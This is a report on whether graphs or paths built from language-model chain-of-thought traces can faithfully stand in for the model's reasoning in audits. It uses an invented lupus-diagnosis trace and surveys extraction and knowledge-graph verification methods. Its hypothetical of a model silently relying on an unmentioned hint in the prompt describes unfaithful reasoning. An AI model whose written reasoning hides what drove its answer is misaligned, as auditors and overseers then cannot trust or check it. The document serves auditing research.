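# Can structured reasoning paths faithfully represent a language model's chain-of-thought for auditing?

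## What the question is: three meanings of a faithful reasoning path

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models do better on problems with several parts if they write out intermediate work, called a chain-of-thought, before they answer. At first, users had to ask for this work in the prompt, the text they give the model. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write it without being asked and often at great length. Here, *trace* means the chain-of-thought text a model writes before its final answer, and *step* means one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or clause.

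A chain-of-thought trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. That makes it attractive to auditors, meaning anyone who has to judge whether a model's answers deserve trust, such as a developer's safety staff or a hospital considering buying a diagnostic tool. Researchers increasingly convert the trace into a graph or a path and check that instead. Whether the converted version can stand in for the reasoning depends on what "faithful" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

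An invented case will serve as the example throughout. A doctor describes a patient and asks a model for the likeliest diagnosis. The model writes this trace:

1. The patient has fever and joint pain.
2. Fever often means infection.
3. The rash after sun exposure points to lupus.
4. Lyme disease also causes rash and joint pain.
5. There was no tick exposure, so Lyme is unlikely.
6. The answer is lupus.

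Lupus is an autoimmune disease, and Lyme disease is a tick-borne bacterial infection. The prompt also included a note that the referring doctor suspects lupus, but that note does not appear in the trace.

### Graphs, paths and the reasons for wanting them

A directed graph consists of points, called nodes, and arrows between them. A *reasoning graph* is a trace redrawn as a directed graph, with steps, claims or entities (such as a disease or a symptom) as nodes and the links from one to the next as arrows. In the lupus trace, arrows plausibly run from step 3 to step 6, from step 4 to step 5 and from step 5 to step 6. A reader could also draw an arrow from step 2 to step 4, because Lyme disease is an infection, but the text never makes that connection. Without that arrow, step 2 is an *off-path step*, meaning that no chain of links leads from it to the final answer.

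A *structured reasoning path*, which is narrower than a graph, is a single chain of entities or claims, with the links between them, that leads from the question to an answer, such as "rash after sun exposure, sign of, lupus". An *extracted path* is one that a second program or model derives from an existing trace. An *elicited path* is one that the audited model writes itself because the prompt asks for it.

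To check a path, an auditor needs something to compare it with, often a *knowledge graph*, which is a database of facts in the form entity, relation, entity. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding Justin Bieber's brother. One stored fact is that Justin Bieber is the child of Jeremy Bieber, and another is that Jeremy Bieber is the father of Jaxon Bieber. Together, these facts form a path to the answer. A path like this is called a *reference path* when an auditor compares a model's path with it. Experts can also write reference paths by hand.

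The simplest reason to convert chains of thought into structured paths is that they can be too long for anyone to read thousands of them carefully. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 produced about 4,150 tokens per attempt on the easiest level and about 19,900 on the hardest, where Kimi K2 averaged about 61,300.

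Counting tokens and right answers is easy, but it hides differences that matter when an auditor compares many cases. Berdoz and colleagues show two successful attempts by the same model at the same puzzle, where one graph is a focused line of deduction and the other a diffuse search. A graph also lets software do some of the checking. The researchers' program tests every verifiable claim, such as whether a given Sudoku cell holds a 9, against the puzzle itself. The check on the arrows is weaker, because a language model assigns them under rules specific to each puzzle and the researchers validated the results by manual inspection. Medicine has no equivalent of the puzzle program, so an auditor of the lupus trace has to rely on a knowledge graph or on experts even to check the claims.

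Other researchers use the graph for computation. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, cite its use in probabilistic inference, fact verification and estimating how much confidence an answer deserves. In their version, an arrow means that answering the later step requires the answer to the earlier one. The graph has no loops (a *directed acyclic graph*), so an error at one step carries forward to every step that depends on it. They observe that researchers in this area rarely test the graph itself, although it can omit a necessary step, connect the wrong steps, jump straight to the conclusion or attach evidence that does not support the claim.

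### Three meanings of "faithful"

*Text fidelity* is how well a graph records the content of the trace. Judging it requires only the graph and the text. Suppose an extraction program reads the lupus trace and draws an arrow from joint pain to lupus. Joint pain is a common symptom of lupus, and a good medical knowledge graph would confirm the link. But step 4 of the trace treats joint pain as evidence for Lyme disease, and no step connects it with lupus. Checking the graph against medical facts will never catch this kind of mistake, which makes the trace look better argued than it was.

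*Factual validity* is whether the steps and links are correct about the world. Suppose that at step 5 the model had written that the lack of a known tick bite rules out Lyme disease. This is wrong, because many people with Lyme disease remember no bite. A graph that recorded the claim word for word would have excellent text fidelity but would contain a medical error.

*Model faithfulness* is whether the steps and links reflect what influenced the model's output. Suppose the graph of the lupus trace is a perfect record and every link in it is medically sound. The model may still have answered "lupus" because the referring doctor suspected it, and steps 2 to 5 may have had no effect on the answer. Comparing the graph with the text or with a textbook could not reveal this, but deleting the doctor's note from the prompt and running the model again might.

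A path can pass this last test and still be factually wrong. If the model's answer depended on a false belief about tick bites, and the trace states that belief, then the trace accurately shows how the model reached a bad diagnosis. This is fairly good for an auditor, who can find the error by reading the trace.

Model faithfulness can fail in two ways. The text may omit something that influenced the model, as it omits the doctor's note, or it may include a step that had no influence. For example, the model might still have answered "lupus" without step 5. A link between steps can mean either semantic support or measured reliance. The *semantic support* of a step is the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could derive it, going by meaning. For step 6, that is roughly steps 3 and 5. A reader can work this out from the text alone. *Measured reliance* is how much the model's later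 output changes when someone removes, masks or replaces an earlier step, so finding it requires an experiment on the model.

Published papers use "faithful" for different meanings among these three, usually without noting the difference. Nguyen and colleagues start from three conditions: the chain-of-thought contains no factual errors, each step begins where the previous one ended, and the final answer is right. In practice, they call a chain-of-thought faithful if its steps, once matched to facts in a knowledge graph, form a path from the question to the answer. This test covers factual validity plus coherence, but it does not measure what the model's answer depended on.

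This difference affects how to read their results. They found that models often reached correct answers through incorrect paths, and that the gap between answer accuracy and path accuracy grew with model size. They suggest that larger models may already have the answer without needing to reason toward it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about faithfulness, which a test of factual validity cannot establish. A model might instead have relied on a wrong step and reached the right answer by luck, or relied on a correct fact missing from the knowledge graph.

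Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, use a different definition, under which a text fails as a faithful explanation when readers cannot tell which steps depend on which. A step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier step and leaving everything else in place changes the meaning of what the model writes at the later step. Readers picked the influential step out of four candidates 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The definition does not require the steps to be true, so a trace full of medical errors could satisfy it.

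The definition covers only dependence between steps, so a complete map of the dependencies among the six steps of the lupus trace would still leave out the doctor's note. Levy and colleagues regard the full causal story of a model's output as an ideal that explanation methods approach but never reach. In practice, therefore, assessing model faithfulness means testing for particular influences.

Liu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating at the outset that they do not mean the third. They examine the reasoning graph "as an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". They ask whether the nodes are meaningful steps with correct answers and evidence, and whether the arrows match what the task requires. Much of the literature would be easier to read if it included a similar statement.

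### The audit as an argument

An auditor who checks the lupus graph against a medical knowledge graph and then approves the model is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The graph records the text correctly.
2. The graph keeps what the audit needs.
3. The reference is a sound standard.
4. The text's steps and links match what the model relied on.

Correct recording and sufficient coverage are separate premises because a graph can be right in everything it contains and still omit something the auditor needs. The path from the rash to lupus is accurate, but it leaves out Lyme disease and the reason for dismissing it, so an auditor couldn't use it to check whether the model's argument dealt with rival diagnoses. The knowledge graph used as the reference may also be flawed. It may lack a true link, in which case the comparison penalizes good reasoning, or store a link without the conditions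 under which it holds, in which case the comparison passes bad reasoning.

The first three premises are enough to support several useful conclusions about a trace as a document. An auditor can conclude that the written case for lupus is medically sound, that step 5 is overstated, or that one trace covers a rival diagnosis that another leaves out. A doctor who reads the trace to form an independent opinion may need nothing more, much as a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it.

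Other conclusions also depend on the premise about what the model relied on. Examples are that the model chose lupus because of the rash, that it would have chosen lupus without the doctor's note, that it will treat the next patient with the same findings in the same way, and that the patient's race or insurance status played no role. People most want an audit to support these conclusions, but comparing the graph with a reference provides no evidence for that premise.

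Finding a fault is also easier than certifying that there is none. To report that a trace contains a false claim about tick bites, an auditor needs a correct record of that claim and a reliable source on Lyme disease. The graph's coverage of other steps hardly matters, unless it omits a later step in which the model withdrew the claim. But an auditor can certify that the whole trace has no faults only if the graph includes every step that could have been wrong.

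### What text an auditor can get

All this assumes that the auditor has the trace. For most of the leading commercial models in late 2026, an outside auditor does not.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain-of-thought. On the Claude 5 generation and later, the field for it is empty by default. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which users can send back in a later request but cannot read. Anthropic originally showed Claude's raw thought process when it introduced extended thinking. Several current models may also refuse a prompt that tries to draw the internal reasoning into the answer, which makes an elicited path harder to obtain.

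OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it serves to developers, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides a summary only on request. It does report the number of reasoning tokens, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An auditor may therefore learn that a paragraph summarizes 20,000 tokens of reasoning without seeing any of them. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, offers summaries and encrypted reasoning for Grok 4.7, according to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*.

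For Gemini 2.5 and newer models, Google's *Thinking* describes "thought summaries", an abbreviated output of the thinking process. Google's documentation for Firebase, its platform for app developers, calls them synthesized versions of the raw thoughts and says that developers must turn them on. Both pages also say that Google's web-based studios show the "full thinking process". But *Thinking* elsewhere describes the panel in one of those studios as a summary, so an auditor should not assume that the text there is raw.

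Full traces come mainly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's own service returns the chain-of-thought itself in a separate field next to the answer. OpenAI gives access to the full chain-of-thought of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but not of its closed models.

An audit based on a summary must first assume, in addition to the four premises above, that the summary preserves everything in the trace that matters to the audit. If a summary of the lupus trace omitted step 5, a perfect graph of the summary would omit it too, and comparing the two would not reveal the gap. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an outsider cannot check this without the raw text.

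When traces are hidden, researchers also can't run the most direct tests of model faithfulness, in which they edit the trace and let the model continue from there. Anthropic instructs users to return its reasoning blocks unchanged, and its system ignores any text that a user inserts into an empty one. Levy and colleagues therefore used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. Outside the AI companies, most evidence on whether a trace matches what the model relied on comes from open models, and an auditor of a closed model has to assume that this evidence applies to it too.

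## How a written trace is turned into a graph

Methods for turning a trace into a graph have up to five stages: cutting the text into units, labeling the units, finding the links between them, merging units that repeat each other, and picking out the part that leads to the answer. Few methods use every stage, and different methods divide the work differently among programs, language models and people. An auditor who sees only the finished graph cannot recover what an early stage discarded.

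### From text to graph

Segmenting a trace takes the least computation when a program splits it at line breaks or at words that tend to open a new thought. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present CoT2Graph, a system they use to predict whether an answer is right. Its parser splits the text at words such as "therefore" and "however" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. They designed it for long traces, of up to 16,000 tokens. Every step of the lupus trace is shorter than 50 characters, so this parser would probably merge the whole trace into one or two nodes, combining the rash, the rival diagnosis and the answer.

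Other methods let a language model correct the program's cuts. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first splits the text at line breaks, then has GPT-5 merge pieces that are too small and divide those that contain several actions. GPT-5 returns only instructions about which pieces to merge or divide, so it cannot reword the trace. This precaution is sensible in an audit because an extractor that paraphrases can repair a bad argument without anyone noticing. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose several groupings of the same pieces. A formula then picks one, favoring steps that are internally coherent, distinct from their neighbors and regular in length.

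*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides traces more finely, splitting a sentence into separate nodes when its clauses have different functions, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Step 5 of the lupus trace would become two nodes, because "There was no tick exposure" repeats a detail of the case and "so Lyme is unlikely" is an inference from it. The split helps an auditor, who must check the exposure against the patient's record and the inference against medical knowledge. One of the researchers segmented 31 traces by hand, and a language model segmented another 1,260.

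Lee and colleagues then give each node one of eight labels. *Reasoning* is for inferences, *Planning* for statements of what to do next, and *Reflection* for judgments on earlier nodes. The others are *Fact* (knowledge that the model brings in from outside the prompt), *Restatement*, *Assumption*, *Example* and *Conclusion*. A further label, *Context*, is for the user's text. Two people labeled each of the 31 traces separately, agreed closely, and then discussed their differences. An auditor can use the labels to decide what kind of check applies. For example, an auditor can look up a *Fact* in a textbook, but "let me double-check" is neither true nor false. A false statement labeled *Assumption* may not be a mistake if the model is arguing by contradiction.

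Li and colleagues tell GPT-5 to judge each node by its role in the whole trace, not by its wording, because a sentence that sounds like a check may be an ordinary inference. GPT-5 also finds every node that states an answer, since some traces contain several. The system then checks each answer, for instance by running the code if the task was to write a program.

Finding the links is harder, partly because there are so many candidates. In Lee and colleagues' data, the open model QwQ-32B averaged 456 nodes per trace on competition mathematics problems. A trace of that length has more than 100,000 possible arrows from an earlier node to a later one, but the actual graphs have far fewer, averaging between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming arrows per node. To find these arrows, Gemini 3 Pro takes one node at a time and lists the earlier nodes that lead to it. Banfi and colleagues use a much smaller model,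 Llama 3.1 8B, which considers every pair of steps, names the relation between them, if any, and rates its strength from 0 to 10. Because each rating covers only two steps, a rating for steps 3 and 6 of the lupus trace would not record whether step 6 also needs step 5.

Xiong and colleagues ask a language model whether each step supports, contradicts or is independent of each later step. They repeat the question because the model may give a different verdict each time. They then subtract the share of "contradicts" verdicts from the share of "supports" verdicts, and typically keep a supporting link if the result is at least 0.4. For example, if seven out of ten verdicts were that step 3 supports step 6, and one was that step 3 contradicts step 6, the score would be 0.6 and the link would stay.

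*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) uses a small classifier here instead of a large language model to check whether one text entails or contradicts another, which takes much less compute. But entailment is a demanding standard for medical evidence. A rash can point to lupus without entailing that the answer is lupus, so such a classifier may well miss the most important link in the lupus trace.

Li and colleagues draw most arrows by rule. They connect each node to the next one in the text, skipping any that GPT-5 labeled irrelevant, and add other arrows where a node corrects, checks or departs from an earlier one. An arrow therefore usually means only that one step came after another. Unless GPT-5 labeled it irrelevant, step 2 of the lupus trace would be linked between steps 1 and 3, and the arrows would not show that the argument never used it.

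Merging is necessary because reasoning models repeat themselves. Jaulmes and Alam mention steps that recur hundreds or thousands of times in one trace. Banfi and colleagues group the steps that their model has linked as repetitions, directly or through other repetitions, and merge each group into one node. In their data, 10.8% of nodes belonged to such a group. Any arrow to or from one of the copies attaches to the merged node, which can produce a loop. Suppose the lupus trace continued after step 6 with "So the rash does point to lupus." One arrow runs from step 3 to step 6 and another from step 6 to the new sentence. Once the program merges the new sentence with step 3, the arrows run from step 3 to step 6 and back.

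A loop in the graph shows that the model returned to a claim, not that the claim supports itself. It cannot represent the order of events, because a model that writes from left to right cannot draw on a step it has not yet written. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) rule out loops for this reason in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. Lee and colleagues avoid them by giving the repeated sentence its own node, with an arrow from the original.

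The last stage reduces the graph to the steps that lead to the answer. Li and colleagues' program lists every forward path from the start of the trace to a correct answer and sorts the paths by length. GPT-5 then checks them, shortest first, until it finds one whose steps are enough to derive the answer. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 150 nodes, and the selected paths averaged about 12. The selected path is the shortest adequate argument in the text, but the model that wrote the trace may have relied on a longer argument, or on nothing in the text. Traces that never reach a correct answer have no such path, although auditors have particular reason to inspect them.

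Berdoz and colleagues keep more claims. For a solved puzzle, they retain every claim that leads, directly or indirectly, to the first statement of some part of the solution. They put claims that only check the solution in a separate verification graph.

### What nodes and links stand for

Two graphs of the same trace can look quite different and both be right, because their nodes and links stand for different things. The table compares the main schemes, including three not mentioned earlier in this report. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) charts medical entities. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns traces into trees with a system called LCoT2Tree. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) groups a model's internal states.

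| Work | A node is | A link means | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | A medical entity | A medical relation | Paths |
| Berdoz and colleagues | A claim about a puzzle | Use of a puzzle rule, or restatement | No loops |
| Lee and colleagues | A sentence or clause | One of 14 discourse relations | No loops |
| Jiang and colleagues | A passage at a given depth | Continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification | Tree |
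| Banfi and colleagues | A step, merged with its repetitions | Inference, background, observation or comment on the reasoning | Loops possible |
| Minegishi and colleagues | A cluster of internal states | The next state visited | Loops possible |

Entity graphs are the easiest to compare with a medical knowledge graph, which has the same form. But a bare relation between two entities can't express uncertainty or details about the particular patient. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a richer scheme with five types of node and seven types of link, which cover features, diagnoses, references to evidence, and findings that discriminate between rival diagnoses, among other things. Such a graph could probably include the lack of tick exposure. The graphs are also larger, with an average of 47 nodes and about 59 links across 750 diagnostic traces.

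The arrows in Berdoz and colleagues' graphs follow the rules of each puzzle, so a reader can in principle check the inferences as well as the claims. The claims are so small that stating the solution of a standard Sudoku takes 81 of them. Medicine has no fixed list of rules for getting from symptoms to a diagnosis, so an arrow in a medical graph tends to record someone's judgment that two claims are connected.

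The 14 link types in *ReasoningFlow* record what a piece of text does in relation to earlier text. An *infer* link runs from a premise to its result, a *verify* link from a claim to the plan for checking it, and a *backtrack* link from a plan to the alternative that replaces it. An *attack* link runs from a node to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. Other links connect a plan with its execution, or a claim with a later expression of doubt about it. With these link types, an auditor can see that the model withdrew a claim, which a graph of only premises and conclusions would not show. The name *support* is misleading because this link joins two nodes that reach the same proposition independently, whereas Xiong and colleagues use "support" to mean that one step backs up another.

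LCoT2Tree first uses a language model to condense the trace into a numbered outline of its main steps. The system then splits the full text at cue words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and the language model assigns each passage to one or more steps of the outline. Fixed rules then determine the shape of the tree. A passage becomes the child of the previous passage if it belongs to a later step, and starts a new branch further up if it returns to an earlier one. The tree makes it easy to see where a model dropped one approach and tried another. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so step 6 of the lupus trace could not have both the rash and the dismissal of Lyme disease as parents.

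Minegishi and colleagues build their graphs from a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, rather than from the meaning of the text. They average the hidden states over each line of the trace, sort the averages from a whole set of questions into 200 clusters and treat each cluster as a node. The arrows follow the order in which the clusters occur in the trace. One cluster included multiplications, for example, and another included remarks such as "Wait, no." A correct multiplication and an incorrect one may fall on the same node, and a loop means that the model returned to a similar internal state. Building the graph involves no test of whether any particular step affected a later one, so the graph does not establish what the model relied on, even though hidden states come from inside the model. Its nodes also contain no claims for an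 auditor to check.

### Premises that work together

Liu, Zhang and Lei define semantic support exactly, and they let a step draw on the original question as well. If q is the question, A the step and S its semantic support, then A follows from q and S but not from q and any smaller part of S. S is empty when A follows from q alone. In practice, a language model determines what follows from what, so the graph is less exact than the definition.

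Step 6 of the lupus trace depends on steps 3 and 5 together. The rash in step 3 favors lupus, but Lyme disease would remain a serious possibility without step 5, which dismisses it. Dismissing Lyme disease does not by itself suggest lupus.

Ordinary arrows cannot show whether step 6 needs both step 3 and step 5 or either one alone, because the graph has an arrow from each step to step 6 in both cases. The difference matters if an auditor finds that step 5 is wrong, since the argument for step 6 then fails only if it needs both steps. A *directed hypergraph* can show the difference because it lets a single arrow start from several nodes. One arrow from steps 3 and 5 together to step 6 means that both are necessary, while a separate arrow from each means that either is enough.

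Liu, Zhang and Lei draw a single arrow to each step from its whole support set. Berdoz and colleagues instead draw a separate ordinary arrow from each premise, which works as long as readers know that the premises of an inference support it jointly. Lee and colleagues adopt a similar convention and choose links so that each node has all the premises it needs and no others. If arrows into a step are always read jointly, the graph cannot show alternative ways to support that step.

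Liu, Zhang and Lei's hypergraph has the same limit, because each step gets only one support set. Suppose the lupus trace had also cited a blood test that was enough to establish the diagnosis by itself. Step 6 would have two possible support sets, one containing steps 3 and 5 and the other containing only the test. The extractor could record only one, so the steps in the other could count as off-path even though the trace gives them as reasons.

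### The lupus trace under two schemes

An entity scheme might reduce the lupus trace to these links:

- patient, has, fever
- patient, has, joint pain
- fever, sign of, infection
- rash after sun exposure, sign of, lupus
- rash, sign of, Lyme disease
- joint pain, sign of, Lyme disease

Step 5 is missing because the scheme has no relation for something that did not happen to this patient. An extractor might instead write "tick exposure, risk factor for, Lyme disease", which is true but could make the case for Lyme disease look stronger. Step 6 adds no link and only marks lupus as the endpoint. The only path to lupus starts from the rash. If the software merges "rash after sun exposure" with "rash", a single node will point to both diagnoses, and the graph will lose the detail that favored lupus.

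Under a step scheme, each numbered sentence is one node, except step 5, which is two. Under the definitions in *ReasoningFlow*, step 1 is a Restatement of the case, steps 2 and 4 are Facts, step 3 is Reasoning, step 5 is a Restatement followed by Reasoning, and step 6 is the Conclusion. An arrow here means, loosely, that a later step draws on an earlier one. Step 1 leads to step 2, which draws on the fever, and to step 4, which draws on the joint pain. Step 4 leads to step 5, and steps 3 and 5 lead jointly to step 6. Step 2 is still off-path because no arrow leaves it, while every other step has a path to the answer.

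That result depends on the loose meaning of the arrow. Under the strict definition of semantic support, the arrow from step 4 to step 5 is hard to justify, because the lack of tick exposure makes Lyme disease unlikely whether or not the disease causes a rash. Step 4 would then be off-path too, and so would step 1, since the prompt already contains the patient's findings. Yet step 4 introduces Lyme disease into the trace. An auditor who trims off-path steps needs to know which meaning the extractor used.

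### Extracted, elicited and executed paths

All the step graphs above come from extraction. Extraction starts from a finished trace, so it cannot affect the model's answer, but each stage can introduce errors into the graph.

Xiang and colleagues instead ask the audited model to write the path, so nobody has to infer how its steps connect. They give GPT-5 mini a multiple-choice medical question and ask for a diagnosis together with paths of medical entities and directed relations. Their software then matches the entities to those in a knowledge graph. Their reason for this approach is that free-form explanations may be incomplete or unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning. This is a weak reason, since a path written on request may have the same problems. The format does make it easier to check the path for medical errors, which is their main purpose, but it provides no evidence that the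 path is faithful to the model's reasoning.

GPT-5 mini writes a hidden reasoning trace, so a path elicited from it is a second account that outsiders cannot compare with the first. Asking for a path may also change how the model approaches the question.

The model can also write a graph, or a program that amounts to one, which other software runs to produce the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei mention this approach, called symbolic execution, among attempts to make chains of thought more faithful. Its advantage is that the answer comes from the written steps, because the software has no other input. In the lupus case, the model might write rules that give each finding a weight, and a program would add up the weights and return a diagnosis. Anyone could then delete the rule about tick exposure, run the program again and see whether the answer changed. But the referring doctor's suspicion could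 still have influenced which rules the model wrote and how much weight it gave the rash.

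## Comparing a model's path with a reference

Xiang and colleagues' system, VeriLLMed, asks GPT-5 mini for a diagnosis and the path behind it. It uses a medical knowledge graph to supply a reference path for each question and to determine whether each step in the model's path is sound. Small choices in the system's definitions determine whether it registers a wrong diagnosis.

### How VeriLLMed builds the two sets of paths

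The questions come from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Xiang and colleagues kept 530 that center on diseases and symptoms. Their knowledge graph, iBKH, combines 18 biomedical data sources and holds about 2.4 million entities, but the system mainly uses its 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. Relations among these include *parent-of*, which connects a broader disease with a narrower one; *resemble*, which connects similar entities; and *present*, which connects a disease with a symptom.

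Before the comparison, the software matches each term the model used to an entity in the graph. It first looks for an identical name. If there is none, it converts the term and the graph's names into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when meanings are similar. It accepts the closest name if the cosine similarity, a measure of closeness with a maximum of 1, is at least 0.9. Otherwise, a language model reads the question and picks the most appropriate of the closest candidates. As described, this last step always returns an entity, so a finding missing from the graph is matched to a nearby entity instead.

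To build the reference, the software finds the shortest routes through the graph from each disease and symptom in the question and answer options to the correct diagnosis. A language model then deletes routes that are irrelevant to the case. It cannot add or change links, so every link in the reference comes from the graph. For the lupus case, if the graph connects rash and joint pain directly to lupus, the reference could consist of just those two links.

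Xiang and colleagues adapted this procedure from *MedReason*, in which Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) used it for a different purpose, to produce explanations for training medical models. Wu, Deng and colleagues knew the answer to each question from the start. Their software found the shortest routes from the question to the answer, then GPT-4o chose up to three for each pair of entities and wrote an explanation based on them. One example runs from difficulty walking through ataxia (a loss of coordination) to medulloblastoma (a brain tumor).

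Wu and colleagues also checked whether a language model could reach the right answer from the explanation alone. Of about 45,000 explanations, 32,682 passed and more than a quarter failed, even though GPT-4o had written all of them to justify the right answer. The failures may come from the routes or from how GPT-4o explained them. Either way, a route to the correct answer isn't always enough to derive it, and VeriLLMed uses the routes directly as references, without this filter.

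The matching can also lose detail. In Wu and colleagues' example, "bilateral optic disc swelling" became "abnormality of the optic disc", which leaves out the swelling and the fact that it affected both eyes. Their similarity threshold was 0.85. VeriLLMed's stricter threshold should produce fewer bad automatic matches, but it also sends more terms to the language model.

### Missing, relation and branch errors

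VeriLLMed's error definitions depend on whether one entity can reach another. Reach(A, B) is 1 if a route along the graph's links leads from A to B, and 0 otherwise. The software can follow *parent-of* links in only one direction, but it can follow *present* and *resemble* links in both.

| Error | What counts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An entity M that is in the reference but not in the model's paths | Reach(M, correct diagnosis) = 1 and Reach(M, model's diagnosis) = 0 |
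| Relation | A step from A to B in the model's paths | Reach(A, B) = 0 |
| Branch | A step from A to B in the model's paths | Reach(A, correct diagnosis) = 1 and Reach(B, correct diagnosis) = 0 |

A missing error is meant to capture a useful finding that the model overlooked. A relation error is a connection with no basis in the graph, and a branch error is a step away from the correct diagnosis. Xiang and colleagues' written definition limits branch errors to steps that the graph supports, but their formula does not, so one step can count as both a relation error and a branch error.

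Only the missing error uses the reference paths. The other two errors depend on the whole graph. This is an advantage because a model that takes a sound but unusual route gets no relation error as long as the graph contains that route.

A sensible step can count as a branch error in differential diagnosis, the practice of listing possible diseases and ruling them out. Suppose the model correctly answers lupus, but its path includes a step from joint pain to Lyme disease, which it considered and then ruled out. If the graph has no route from Lyme disease to lupus, that step is a branch error.

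A missing error, however, cannot occur when the model answers correctly. The model's diagnosis and the correct diagnosis are then the same entity, so a missing error would require M to both reach it and not reach it. GPT-5 mini answered 81.5% of the questions correctly, so the system could not report an overlooked finding in any of those cases. If the model answered lupus because of the referring doctor's note and wrote only "joint pain, sign of, lupus", the system would find no error of any kind.

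### A wrong diagnosis that passes

Suppose instead that the model answers Lyme disease in the lupus case, never mentions the rash, and writes the single step "joint pain, sign of, Lyme disease". In a toy graph for this case, the rash after sun exposure links to lupus, and joint pain links to both diseases. The reference therefore contains the rash, joint pain and lupus.

If links run only from symptom to disease, the definitions work as intended. The rash reaches lupus but not Lyme disease, so its absence is a missing error. The step from joint pain to Lyme disease is a branch error, because joint pain reaches lupus but Lyme disease doesn't reach it. That step is not a relation error, because joint pain is a sign of Lyme disease.

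But VeriLLMed's definition makes the links between symptoms and diseases two-way, which changes the result:

| Is there a route? | One-way links | Two-way links |
|---|---|---|
| Rash to lupus | Yes | Yes |
| Rash to Lyme disease | No | Yes, through lupus and joint pain |
| Joint pain to lupus | Yes | Yes |
| Joint pain to Lyme disease | Yes | Yes |
| Lyme disease to lupus | No | Yes, through joint pain |
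| **Errors** | **Rash missing; branch error at Lyme disease** | **None** |

Both errors disappear, so a path that ignores the most important finding and reaches the wrong disease passes every test. The definition sets no limit on route length. A limit of one link would bring back both errors. A limit of two would bring back only the "missing" error, because the route from the rash to Lyme disease has three links, while the route from Lyme disease to lupus has two.

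This problem would be worse in a real graph. Two-way links join all diseases that share symptoms, directly or through other diseases, into one cluster where every entity can reach every other. No error of any type can occur within a cluster, and common symptoms such as fever could make clusters very large.

Yet VeriLLMed reported many errors. Either the graph has too few links to connect most of the diseases, or the software applies a stricter rule than the published formula. An auditor needs to know which, because the error counts depend on it.

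### What the walkthroughs tested

Xiang and colleagues describe two sessions in which experts who had helped develop the system used it to improve the model's answers. One expert looked for entities missing from the model's paths. In one region of the graph, where the model's accuracy was only 75.8%, its paths often omitted fever. The model's wrong answers in these cases were mostly infections, whereas the correct answers were more often immune-mediated or allergic diseases.

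The expert then added examples from questions outside the 530 to the prompt. In each, the patient had vague symptoms and the right answer was not an infection. With these examples, the model correctly answered all eight questions it had missed in this way, and its overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%.

The other expert examined relation errors, which were most common around itching. The model's paths tended to lead from itching to infections and skin disorders, while the reference paths led to autoimmune diseases and chronic diseases of other organs. Examples of paths like the reference ones raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.5%.

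These gains amount to about 15 and 21 more correct answers out of 530. In the fever session, only eight of the additional correct answers fit the pattern the expert had found, so almost half of the net gain came from other questions. Neither expert tried unrelated examples or ran the model again, which would have shown how much accuracy varies anyway. They also measured the improvement on the same questions in which they had found the pattern. Xiang and colleagues say that the sessions were not controlled studies.

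The errors are also questionable, because at least some of them probably reflect gaps in the graph. By the formula, fever counts as missing only if the graph has no route from fever to the disease the model named. Those diseases were mostly infections, and many infections cause fever. Likewise, a step from itching to a skin disorder is a relation error only if the graph has no route between them, yet itching is one of the most common symptoms of skin disease. The experts may still have identified a real weakness in the model's answers, since the model did favor infections in cases where something else was right.

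Neither session tested model faithfulness, because the experts changed the prompt and not the path. Comparing the questions with the answers could reveal a bias toward infections, and the added examples might have corrected it even if the paths were unrelated to how the model reached its diagnoses. The paths are elicited, so they are a separate report rather than the model's trace. A test of faithfulness would use the path to predict the model's behavior. For instance, if a path omits fever because the model ignored it, deleting fever from the question should leave the answer unchanged.

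Xiang and colleagues also interviewed six researchers and students who had not worked on the system. All six preferred it to their usual practice, which for most was reading wrong answers one by one. This is good evidence that the display is useful to developers, but none of the six was described as a practicing doctor who could judge whether the errors were medically real.

### Matching each step to one fact

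Nguyen and colleagues had compared paths with a knowledge graph two years earlier, using general knowledge instead of medicine. Their prompt contained five worked examples, which taught the model to write short numbered steps. The software then looked for one stored fact to represent each step. It compared the embedding of the step with those of the facts, took the ten closest facts and scored each one:

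score = (similarity + match of first entity + match of second entity) / 3

Entity match scores range from 0, when the entity's name does not appear in the step, to 1, for a complete match. The software keeps the fact with the highest score. If that score is below 0.7, the step is a factual error. If all steps pass, the matched facts must still form an unbroken chain to the correct answer.

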